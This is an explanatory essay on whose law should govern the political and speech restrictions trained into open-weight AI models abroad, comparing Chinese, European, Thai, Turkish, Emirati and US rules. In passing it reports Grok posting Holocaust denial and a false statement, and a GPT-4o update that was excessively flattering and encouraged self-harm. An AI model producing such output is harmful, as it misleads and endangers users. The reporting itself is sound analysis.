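# Whose law an open-weight AI model's built-in restrictions should follow abroad

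## What crosses the border when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it responds. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models, both Chinese, are open-weight models, and so are Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer, the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights, usually also trains it to decline some requests and to handle others in a particular way. Much of this training is for safety, such as teaching the model not to explain how to make a nerve agent. Some of it comes from the developer's home law, the law of the country where the developer is established, and countries differ widely in what they forbid people to say. China bars AI services from including certain political content in their answers, Germany punishes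 Holocaust denial, and Thailand punishes insults to the king.

A built-in restriction is a refusal, omission or slant that comes from the model's weights, so every unmodified copy has it. People run those copies in countries where the developer's home law has no force and where the constitution may protect speech that the model refuses to produce. Any answer to the legal and political question of whose law the restriction should follow there depends on what a download contains.

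### Weights and the serving layer

A language model is a network of small processing units arranged in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve the next attempt. A model declines to discuss a topic because of the numerical values of its weights. The weights contain no written rule that someone could delete, so anyone who wants to remove the refusal has to change those values.

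People rarely use a model in this bare form. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. The software around a model is its serving layer, which belongs to the deployer, the person or organisation that runs a copy. DeepSeek is both developer and deployer when someone uses DeepSeek's app. If a hospital in Canada runs a downloaded copy of R1 on its own machines, the hospital is the deployer and DeepSeek has no part in the serving layer.

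Some developers keep a model to themselves. Others offer it through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on computers they control. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, usually without the training data or the training code, so Bengio and colleagues do not count most such releases as "open source".

### Where a restriction can sit

Someone who wants to stop a model from discussing a subject can act at four points, and the earliest is the selection of training data. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of filtered examples from across the internet. If the filter removes every document about an event, the model will have little information about it. If the documents stay in but a government's version of the event greatly outnumbers the others, the model's account is likely to lean that way. This slant can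 arise without anyone intending it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Waight and colleagues, who found state-controlled media in training data and found that exposure to it shifted models towards more favourable portrayals of the leaders and institutions it promotes.

Post-training comes later, and here the developer works mostly on how the model behaves. In one common method, people compare possible answers and the algorithm rewards the model for the kind they prefer. If they always prefer a polite refusal when a certain subject comes up, the model learns to refuse, but it usually keeps the underlying knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it. This matters to anyone who later tries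 to undo the restriction, because a model trained to refuse often still contains the withheld knowledge, while one that was never trained on text about an event has none to recover.

System instructions, by contrast, are text that the deployer places ahead of the user's message to set the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. The model processes them anew in every conversation, and they don't change its weights. The last possibility is a filter, a separate program that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as forbidden.

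Of these, only data selection and post-training affect the weights, so only their effects are sure to travel with them. Liu and colleagues frame this in terms of jurisdiction, writing that a restriction in the weights accompanies every copy, whereas one in the serving layer binds the provider's own service. A developer can include recommended instructions or a filter in the same download, but the deployer can leave them out. Casper and colleagues call external safeguards of this sort trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

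Someone who asks a sensitive question in a developer's own app and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the weights or a filter produced it. Liu and colleagues, who compared political refusals across ten models, concede that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the two, although the extra reluctance they measured on Chinese politics also appeared among open-weight models.

Governments sometimes dictate whether a developer must put restrictions in the weights or can use a separate filter. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it, all of which a filter could do. The provider must also make corrections through measures such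 as "model optimization training", which changes the weights. Article 7 adds duties about the training data, including its accuracy and objectivity, and a Chinese technical standard sets tests for the model's answers. A developer could in principle train one version for its Chinese service and publish another for everybody else, but it would then have to train and test two models instead of one. If it publishes the weights behind its domestic service, foreign users receive whatever the domestic rules led it to train in.

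### A worldwide download

A developer who publishes weights uploads a set of files once to a platform such as Hugging Face, and people copy them from wherever they are. The developer seldom knows where the copies run. "Export" is a slightly misleading word for this, because an ordinary export has a consignee, a country of destination and a border where an official can inspect the goods or turn them back. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts general-purpose models with older AI systems built for a single task, which typically stayed on infrastructure within one jurisdiction. General-purpose models cross jurisdictions easily, even though training or running them may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

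The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own machines, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, for which no such reversal is possible. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, revoke access, update safeguards and shut it down, among other controls, but loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy.

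Most writing on this loss of control is about dangerous capabilities, but the loss applies just as much to restrictions on speech. A government that tightens its speech law cannot add the new rule to existing copies. Nor can a developer that comes to regret a restriction remove it from them, though it can publish new weights and hope that people switch.

Distribution platforms are the closest thing to a border post. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats them as the natural place for access controls once weights are public. A platform can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but removal does not affect copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere.

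A developer could also forbid particular uses in the licence that accompanies the files, but few popular models have such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, and under the standard definition of open source, a licence may not restrict the field in which people use the work. Open-source licences are also essentially copyright licences, and there is some doubt whether copyright covers weights, because it requires a human author.

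Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as the product of many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several countries. Developers in three countries may have modified or redistributed a model before someone in a fourth uses it, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for what it produces.

### Grounds of authority and the power to enforce

No general treaty settles which state may regulate what, so states rely on a handful of customary grounds, which Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* sets out. The basic one is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. Another is nationality, which lets a state regulate its citizens abroad and, according to Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), its companies too. The effects principle lets a state regulate what foreigners do abroad if their conduct has substantial effects on the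 state's own territory. American courts developed it against price-fixing cartels, and the European Union has since used similar reasoning against American technology companies. States do not agree on its exact content. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) lists effects under territory, while the American Law Institute's restatement of the law, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, gives them a separate section.

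A state might also invoke the protective principle against speech abroad about its rulers. The principle lets a state punish foreign acts that threaten its essential interests, such as counterfeiting its currency or plotting a coup. Kamminga considers the principle valid but its conditions badly defined, so a state could decide that an insult to its monarch threatens its security.

A law has extraterritorial reach when it is meant to govern conduct or people outside the country that made it. None of the grounds for claiming jurisdiction outranks the others, so several states can have a reasonable claim to regulate the same event. Ryngaert mentions one limit, the need for a "genuine connection" between the state and the matter it regulates, but observes that international law does not define the phrase and that states seldom invoke it against each other. Ryngaert also raises a problem of fairness,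 since someone who puts material online without aiming it at a particular country cannot know every country's criminal laws. This problem is, if anything, greater for a developer of weights, who publishes no particular text and cannot foresee what users will ask for. Such disputes already involve language models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* cites the disagreement between the United States and the European Union over whether the EU's Digital Services Act should apply to American providers of language models, and how that would affect free speech in America.

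International law gives states more freedom to make rules about events abroad than to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, Turkish nationals had died, and Turkey put a French national on trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to events abroad, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. Kamminga and Ryngaert both think the court overstated that discretion, since in practice states look for a recognised connection before they legislate for events elsewhere. The limit on enforcement still stands, so a country can make a foreigner's act abroad a crime yet have no lawful way to arrest the person.

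A state can still act at home, against people who enter the country, property they hold there, or the network itself. Under Article 20 of the Chinese measures, for example, when a service provided from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the state internet department tells other authorities to use "technical measures" against it. Other states may also resist. When Congress passed a law in 1996 to penalise non-American firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated, the countries affected protested and adopted statutes to block it, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement.

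### A running example

This case is invented, but the laws in it are real. A developer in China trains a model, uses it in a chat service for the Chinese public, and publishes the weights. A company in the United States offers the weights for download and runs a copy of the model on a website open to users worldwide. Two people use that website, one in Germany and one in Thailand. Each asks the model for three things: an account of the killings in Beijing in June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests; a text denying the Holocaust; and a satire of the Thai king.

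The request about Tiananmen involves the developer's home law. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's measures bars content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. An official could easily read it to cover an account of the killings, although it does not mention 1989. China's connection is with the developer, a Chinese company that trained the model in China. Neither user is in China, and Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public on the mainland. Germany and Thailand have no law against describing the killings, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution would protect the American company if it published such a description itself.

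German law is the obvious candidate for the Holocaust-denial text. Section 130(3) of the criminal code, as translated in CJAD's *Incitement*, covers anyone who publicly "approves of, denies or downplays" Nazi genocide in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace. The journal JUSTICE (2026) gives the example of saying that Auschwitz was a labour camp, not an extermination camp. Under the *German Criminal Code* (1998), an offence takes place both where the offender acted and where any result that forms part of the offence occurs. A separate clause covers certain material made available to the public in Germany from abroad by Germans or people who make their living in Germany. China also has a possible claim, because Article 4 bars content that promotes ethnic hatred. If the person asking is in Thailand, Germany has little territorial connection. In the United States, the First Amendment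 generally protects even this text.

The satire falls under Article 112 of Thailand's criminal code, which punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. *The unsayable* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), counts at least 461 people prosecuted under the article between May 2014 and July 2026. Online expression accounts for 55% of the cases since November 2020. Prosecutors often add charges under the Computer Crimes Act, which the authorities have used against people who create, share or facilitate access to online content. The Thai *Criminal Code* (1956) treats an offence as committed in Thailand if its consequences foreseeably occur there. Section 7 also makes certain security offences, including Article 112, punishable in Thailand even when committed abroad. The section does not limit this to Thais, so its wording could cover the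 user in Germany as well as the one in Thailand.

In each exchange, a prosecutor would also have to decide whose act the answer was. The user asked for it, the American company ran the computer that generated it, and the developer trained the model to answer or refuse.

There are three main views on which rules a model's built-in restrictions should follow in such a case. The first is that they should follow the developer's home law wherever the model runs. The second is that they should follow the law of the user's country, so the German and the Thai user may get different answers from the same model. The third is that one standard should govern every copy in every country.

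## What different countries' laws require of a model's answers

Under each of the three views, a developer has to consult some country's rules, which differ in the topics they cover and whom they apply to. Most countries' rules apply to people who publish forbidden content, and some also apply to companies that host it. China has gone further with a standard for testing the model's own output, which affects how developers train the weights.

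### China

China's Interim Measures put the main duty on the service provider, whether it offers the service through an app or a programming interface. Article 4 bars content that harms the nation's image or unity, incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes terrorism, or is obscene, as well as "fake and harmful information". It also protects other people's reputation, honour and privacy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it can hardly argue that the user, or nobody, was the speaker.

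Article 17 requires a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The detailed tests are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2025 by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in force since 1 November 2025.

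The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law just by departing from it. The standard is still hard to ignore in practice, since its introduction lists the filing of services among its uses. An earlier technical document, which AGORA reproduces as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told providers to submit a safety assessment report when they filed. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, recommended standards become obligations in practice once regulators refer to them in enforcement. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models circulate abroad, helped draft this standard. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new versions so quickly.

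Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of other people. The other two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter only for specialised services such as medical information. The list doesn't mention 1989, Taiwan or any leader by name, so its political content depends on the test questions people write. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft of a companion standard on training data, notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light.

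The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, the provider must examine a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check after collecting. A source can be a whole internet domain, so if 6% of the sampled pages from a foreign newspaper's website contain such material, the provider must exclude the entire site, including its football reports. It must then filter the data it does collect. Assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must pass. They also check at least a tenth of all the data by automated means, and 98% of that must pass. These data rules could produce the restrictions that are hardest to undo, because they keep the knowledge out of the model.

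The assessment of the model's answers requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated every month. The questions must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk. They must also cover every language the service supports, so a provider that offers its service in English needs restrictions that work in English as well as Chinese. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions for human checking and at least 1,000 for automated checking. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

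The 90% requirement applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as original content that comes directly from the model without further processing. A filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user therefore cannot raise the score. A provider with an unrestricted model and an excellent filter could show its users nothing illegal and still fail. To pass, it has to change what the model tends to write. The standard suggests training methods for this, such as optimising the model against the test questions and then retesting it, or fine-tuning it on examples that human annotators have labelled for safety.

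The standard makes built-in restrictions likely but does not guarantee them. System instructions shape an answer before the model writes it, so a provider could argue that the result is still raw output. If the provider passed the test that way and then published the weights without the instructions, foreign users would not receive the restriction. Providers also still need filters. The assessment calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and providers must screen what users type. The filter can deal with the tenth of answers that the model is allowed to get wrong.

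A model could pass the 90% test by refusing everything, because a refusal contains no forbidden content. The standard prevents this with two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should not. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. Under Appendix B, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and at most 5% of those drawn from the second. With samples of 300, that allows up to 15 errors per sample.

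The bank of questions a model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to discuss Chinese history while avoiding anything that harms the national image. The easiest way to do both is soft censorship, which means leaving out or playing down key facts. Whoever compiles the question banks decides whether a model should refuse or answer a question about 1989.

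### Germany and France

German and French law on the Nazi period applies to speakers. In Germany, denying the Holocaust in public carries up to five years in prison. Section 86a of the criminal code also punishes the public use of Nazi symbols, except for purposes such as art, research, teaching and reporting. In France, the Gayssot Act of 1990 made it an offence to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity, punishable by up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. French regulations also forbid wearing or displaying Nazi insignia in public, except in films, exhibitions and the like that depict the period.

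Neither country's offence mentions models or requires a developer to train one in any particular way. A deployer can comply by using a filter. Both offences also depend on context, which a trained refusal can't easily take into account. A teacher in Hamburg might ask for a typical piece of denialist propaganda for a class to analyse, while posting the same text on a public page without comment could be a crime. The offences also depend on publicity, and it is doubtful whether an answer that only one user sees is public denial by anyone, at least until the user posts it.

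That doubt does not arise in the leading case on chatbot output, because the chatbot posted in public. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. According to the German broadcaster DW, it wrote in a widely shared French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection". It later wrote that the post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that more than a million people died in the gas chambers there. An existing criminal investigation of X was extended to cover Grok's Auschwitz statements in November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. Paris prosecutors searched the company's offices during the same investigation, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*.

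Nobody has settled who made the statement. The French League of Human Rights said it would file its complaint "against X", according to The Yeshiva World's *France Opens Criminal Probe Into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Over Holocaust Denial*. The phrase is a play on words, since a French complaint against X is one against a person unknown. The League considered the origin of the posts legally unclear. Prosecutors have nonetheless pursued the companies and their managers. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May they asked investigating judges to place xAI, X and Musk under formal investigation. Reuters mentions manipulated algorithms, child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes but not the Holocaust posts, so it is uncertain how much those posts still matter to the case. In late August a senior Paris prosecutor was still calling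 for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false statement Grok had posted about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. xAI had both trained Grok and run the account that posted the statement. With an open-weight model, the developer and the deployer are often different companies, and the court's reasoning applies more easily to the deployer.

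### Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Thailand's Article 112, on insults to the king, also punishes the speaker and does not require an audience. In 2011 a court sentenced Ampon Tangnoppakul to twenty years in prison over four text messages sent to an official's phone. A private chat with a model offers less protection in Thailand than in Germany, at least to a user who passes the result on to someone else. Deployers also face a risk under the Computer Crimes Act, because a service provider that knowingly allows certain illegal content on its system can face the same penalty as the person who put it there. Section 133 of the Thai criminal code covers insults to foreign heads of state.

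In Turkey, Article 299 of the penal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and more if the insult is public. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* that a conviction under the article had violated freedom of expression, and called on Turkey to amend the law accordingly. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced vulgar replies about President Erdoğan, an Ankara court ordered some of its posts blocked and the city's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. The order did not require xAI to retrain the model.

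The United Arab Emirates has a broader offence. Under its 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime, anyone who publishes material online to mock the state, its institutions or its founding leaders, or to damage their reputation, faces up to five years in prison. Other provisions cover online insults in general, and a separate 2023 law covers hate speech. In September 2025 the country's Media Council warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval breaches its content standards. Even this warning concerns the people who make and publish the material.

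### The United States

The First Amendment prevents Congress and the states from banning speech outside a few narrow categories, such as incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation and obscenity. Holocaust denial by itself falls into none of them, and the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that even an outrageous parody of a public figure is protected. Because the amendment restrains only the government, a private developer is free to make a model that refuses to discuss a subject. If a model trained in China declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown with a user in Ohio, the refusal doesn't violate the user's constitutional rights.

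Whether a model's output counts as speech at all is less certain. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Rochefort (2026), in *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder*, reports that xAI has sued a US state on free speech grounds over its law against generating nude images of people without their consent. xAI also wants users to be held responsible for what they request, and Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes its suit against a user whom it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to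 make illegal images.

The US government has more freedom to set conditions on the models it buys than to regulate models by law. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to write these principles into contracts. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and prioritizes historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

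Under the memorandum, an agency that wants more assurance may ask a vendor which parts of the training took place abroad and what changes anyone made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor offering a Chinese model could have to disclose changes made to pass GB/T 45654-2025. Agencies need not apply the memorandum to models they acquire under a free open-source licence, but they should check such models before use. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own models.

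The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, spent 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes a term from the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which a system "must not refuse" government work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. That term applied to the serving layer, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* points out that a vendor could comply without retraining the model or altering its weights. The March draft also prohibited foreign AI systems. By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA had replaced this prohibition with a duty to maximise the use of models from US-incorporated companies but kept the two principles.

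The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model that answers factual questions with accuracy and objectivity. Because the duty covers training, it applies to the weights as well as the serving layer. The government may test a model for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

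The clause also treats open-weight models separately, defining them as models whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Prime contractors needn't pass the foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models, where everything is public, but Wiley notes that open-weight models get no such exception. The clause governs GSA's contracts, while the OMB memorandum still applies across the executive branch and expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

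### Five requests compared

The table applies these rules to the three requests from the running example and two more. Its entries are interpretations, and few courts have applied any of these rules to a model. General laws, such as those against incitement, still apply where the table lists "No specific ban."

| Request | China | Germany and France | Thailand | Turkey | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
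| Factual account of the 1989 killings in Beijing | Likely ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Protected; GSA contractors must make reasonable efforts to answer factually |
| Text denying the Holocaust | Possible ban, as ethnic hatred | Ban on public denial | No specific ban | No specific ban | Possible ban, as hate speech | Protected |
| Satire of the Thai king | General rule on reputation | General insult law | Ban | General insult law | General insult law | Protected |
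| Insulting poem about the Turkish president | General rule on reputation | General insult law | Ban, as insult to a foreign head of state | Ban | General insult law | Protected |
| Question about China's political system | Model should answer, within Article 4 | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban | Protected; GSA contractors must make reasonable efforts to answer factually |

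General insult laws can significantly restrict a model's answers. In 2016 the German comedian Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Erdoğan on television. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case, and Germany then abolished its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state. A Hamburg court still prohibited Böhmermann from repeating most of the poem because it violated Erdoğan's personal rights. A model that wrote a similar poem for a German user might therefore produce unlawful text, even though Germany has no counterpart to Turkey's Article 299.

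### Conflicts that a refusal resolves

Most of the disagreements in the table are forbid–permit conflicts, in which one country bans an answer and another allows it. A model that always refuses the request complies with both laws, because the second country doesn't require the answer. For example, Thailand bans the satire of its king and the United States protects it, but no American law requires a developer to supply it.

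A developer can comply with two countries' laws even when they forbid opposite answers. Cyprus made it a crime in 2015 to deny the Armenian genocide. In Turkey, prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk in 2005 with insulting Turkishness after a remark about the killing of Armenians. A developer whose model wrote nothing on the subject would break neither country's law.

When a model refuses content because one country bans it, users in countries that allow it can lose access too. Suppose a developer trains one model to refuse everything that any of these countries specifically bans. Americans would lose the account of 1989 and both pieces of satire, all of which American law protects. A German historian would lose sample propaganda that German law may allow for research. Adding another country's bans can only increase the number of refusals.

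### Conflicts that no fixed answer resolves

A forbid–require conflict is harder, because one country bans an answer that another requires. A model that behaves the same way everywhere must break one of the two rules. How often this happens depends on how often governments require an answer rather than just permit it.

None of the general speech laws described above requires a model to say anything. The criminal laws of Germany, France, Thailand, Turkey and the UAE all forbid speech, and the First Amendment makes it difficult for an American government to compel it. Governments do require chatbot services to say some things, but these are mostly disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and a California law requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. No country in the table forbids either of these messages.

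The two remaining requirements, the Chinese bank of questions to answer and the American purchasing conditions, conflict most clearly over the account of 1989. A Chinese assessor would probably fail the account, while an American agency could object to a refusal or to an answer that left out the deaths. The conflict is narrower on China's political system. Both governments want an answer, and a dry description of how the National People's Congress works could satisfy both. They would disagree on a question such as whether Chinese elections are free, where an accurate reply might harm China's national image.

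The conflict between the Chinese and American rules is limited. A model can pass the Chinese test even if up to 10% of its sampled answers fail, though Article 14 still requires a provider to correct illegal content once it discovers it. The American clause requires only reasonable efforts. A developer can also avoid the Chinese rule by not offering a public service in China, and the American one by not taking federal contracts. A developer that only posts weights online under a free licence has no contract with an American agency.

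For two of the five requests, then, one country forbids an answer that another requires, and both conflicts involve the same two governments. The five requests were chosen to illustrate national differences, so they cannot show how common such conflicts are worldwide, and a country could create more of them by requiring models to affirm an official history. Under present rules, though, a developer that publishes one set of weights will seldom be unable to comply with two countries' laws at once. Much more often, it can comply with both by refusing, which denies the answer to users whose own law allows it.

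## The case for the developer's home law

On the home-law view, a developer trains its model to satisfy the law of the country where it is established, and that country's prohibitions and permissions apply wherever anyone runs a copy. The developer doesn't have to refuse whatever any country bans, which would produce a model that refuses a great deal. A French developer would have to think about the Gayssot Act but could ignore Thailand's Article 112, so a user in Bangkok could get a satire of the king from its model.

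The best argument for applying the developer's home law is that the developer can't ignore that law without moving, because police can search its offices and courts can fine it. It can often ignore the law of a distant country where it has no staff or property. If the two laws conflict, a rule favouring the foreign one would require the company to break the law where it is most exposed to enforcement. The home state is also the only state whose power to enforce its law against the developer is undisputed, since it acts on its own territory.

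A developer cannot recall a model's files once they have been downloaded, so it has to settle on its rules before the first download. By then it can find out what its own country's law requires, but it can't realistically do the same for nearly two hundred legal systems, especially if it is a university laboratory with no legal department. Ryngaert worries about people who put material online without knowing every country's criminal law, and that problem largely disappears if only one country's law applies.

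Deployers also gain some predictability. A bank in Brazil choosing a model can look up where the developer is established, read what that country forbids, and test the model on those subjects. If it dislikes the results, it can choose a model from another country or modify this one. Models from countries with different laws will also tend to have different restrictions, so one may answer a question that another declines.

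Home courts can act only against the developer, however. They could punish the company or order it to publish a corrected version, but the company no longer controls the weights it has already published, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### The country-of-origin principle in the EU

The nearest legal model is Article 3 of the European Union's 2000 e-commerce directive, which makes each member state responsible for supervising the online services established on its territory. Other member states may not restrict those services by imposing their own requirements in the areas the directive covers, including advertising and the content of a service. A company established in Ireland that complies with Irish law can therefore serve customers in Austria without meeting stricter Austrian rules.

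Austria passed a law requiring communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for handling reports of illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, which all have their European bases in Ireland, objected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with them that Austria could not impose general duties of this kind on services from other member states.

A state can still act against a particular service if it has a serious reason, such as protecting consumers or fighting incitement to hatred. Except in urgent cases, it must first ask the home state to deal with the problem and must notify the European Commission. That procedure does not prevent court proceedings or criminal investigations. The principle does not cover copyright or consumer contracts.

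Austria can tolerate Irish supervision because the two countries already share many rules and institutions. Both belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish certain forms of Holocaust denial, so the French and German offences have counterparts elsewhere in the Union. A common court settles disputes, and each government has a vote on the common rules. Under the directive's preamble, the home authority should protect all the Union's citizens, not just its own. Even so, the member states kept an exception for hate speech.

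Germany and China have no such arrangement. They have no common court for these disputes and no agreement on political speech, and Chinese officials have no duty to look after German readers. The directive doesn't cover providers established outside the Union, so DeepSeek could not rely on it. It is also doubtful whether posting weights free of charge counts as an online service under the directive. The analogy is a decent argument for letting a French model run in Germany under French rules, but a much weaker one for treating a model trained in China the same way, because Germany and China disagree about the speech in question.

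### Open release and control in Beijing

Chinese policy comes closest to applying the home-law view, although Beijing has not declared it a principle. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading that line alone, because Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". China's regulation of generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

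China's government has supported openness in AI since its national AI plan of 2017. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), it has mostly done so by creating favourable conditions rather than directly subsidising developers of open-weight models, and DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state help. The paper also cites reports that some DeepSeek executives later faced travel restrictions.

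Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The models' built-in restrictions may be part of the reason. Webster thinks officials are confident of their control over the domestic internet, with its identity checks and surveillance, and adds that the models are released with "some degree of political discipline" in their weights. If that is right, the restrictions make open release easier for Beijing to accept at home, and foreign users get the restrictions as a by-product.

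The Chinese government's statements about foreign countries instead support following the law of the place of use. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023 and which calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abiding by their laws". The Interim Measures, too, apply only to services for the public in mainland China.

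Beijing gives up very little by making such a pledge, though. Foreign speech laws seldom require a model to answer a question, so a Chinese developer can usually obey them and still ship its home restrictions everywhere. Wang argues that Beijing is systematically driving the adoption of models that tilt answers in its favour. The promotion of Chinese models is well documented, but it is an inference that Beijing promotes them to spread the restrictions. The cost of training a second, less restricted version for export would explain much of why the models sent abroad carry them.

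The limited scope of the Measures also weakens the argument from conflicting duties. If they do not cover weights published for foreigners, a Chinese developer that released a less restricted version abroad would not violate them. It might still hesitate, since other Chinese laws on national security and cybersecurity apply to it, and officials can show displeasure informally.

### American exports and American values

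President Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (23 July 2025), aims to have American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It set up a programme under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can back the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and other financing.

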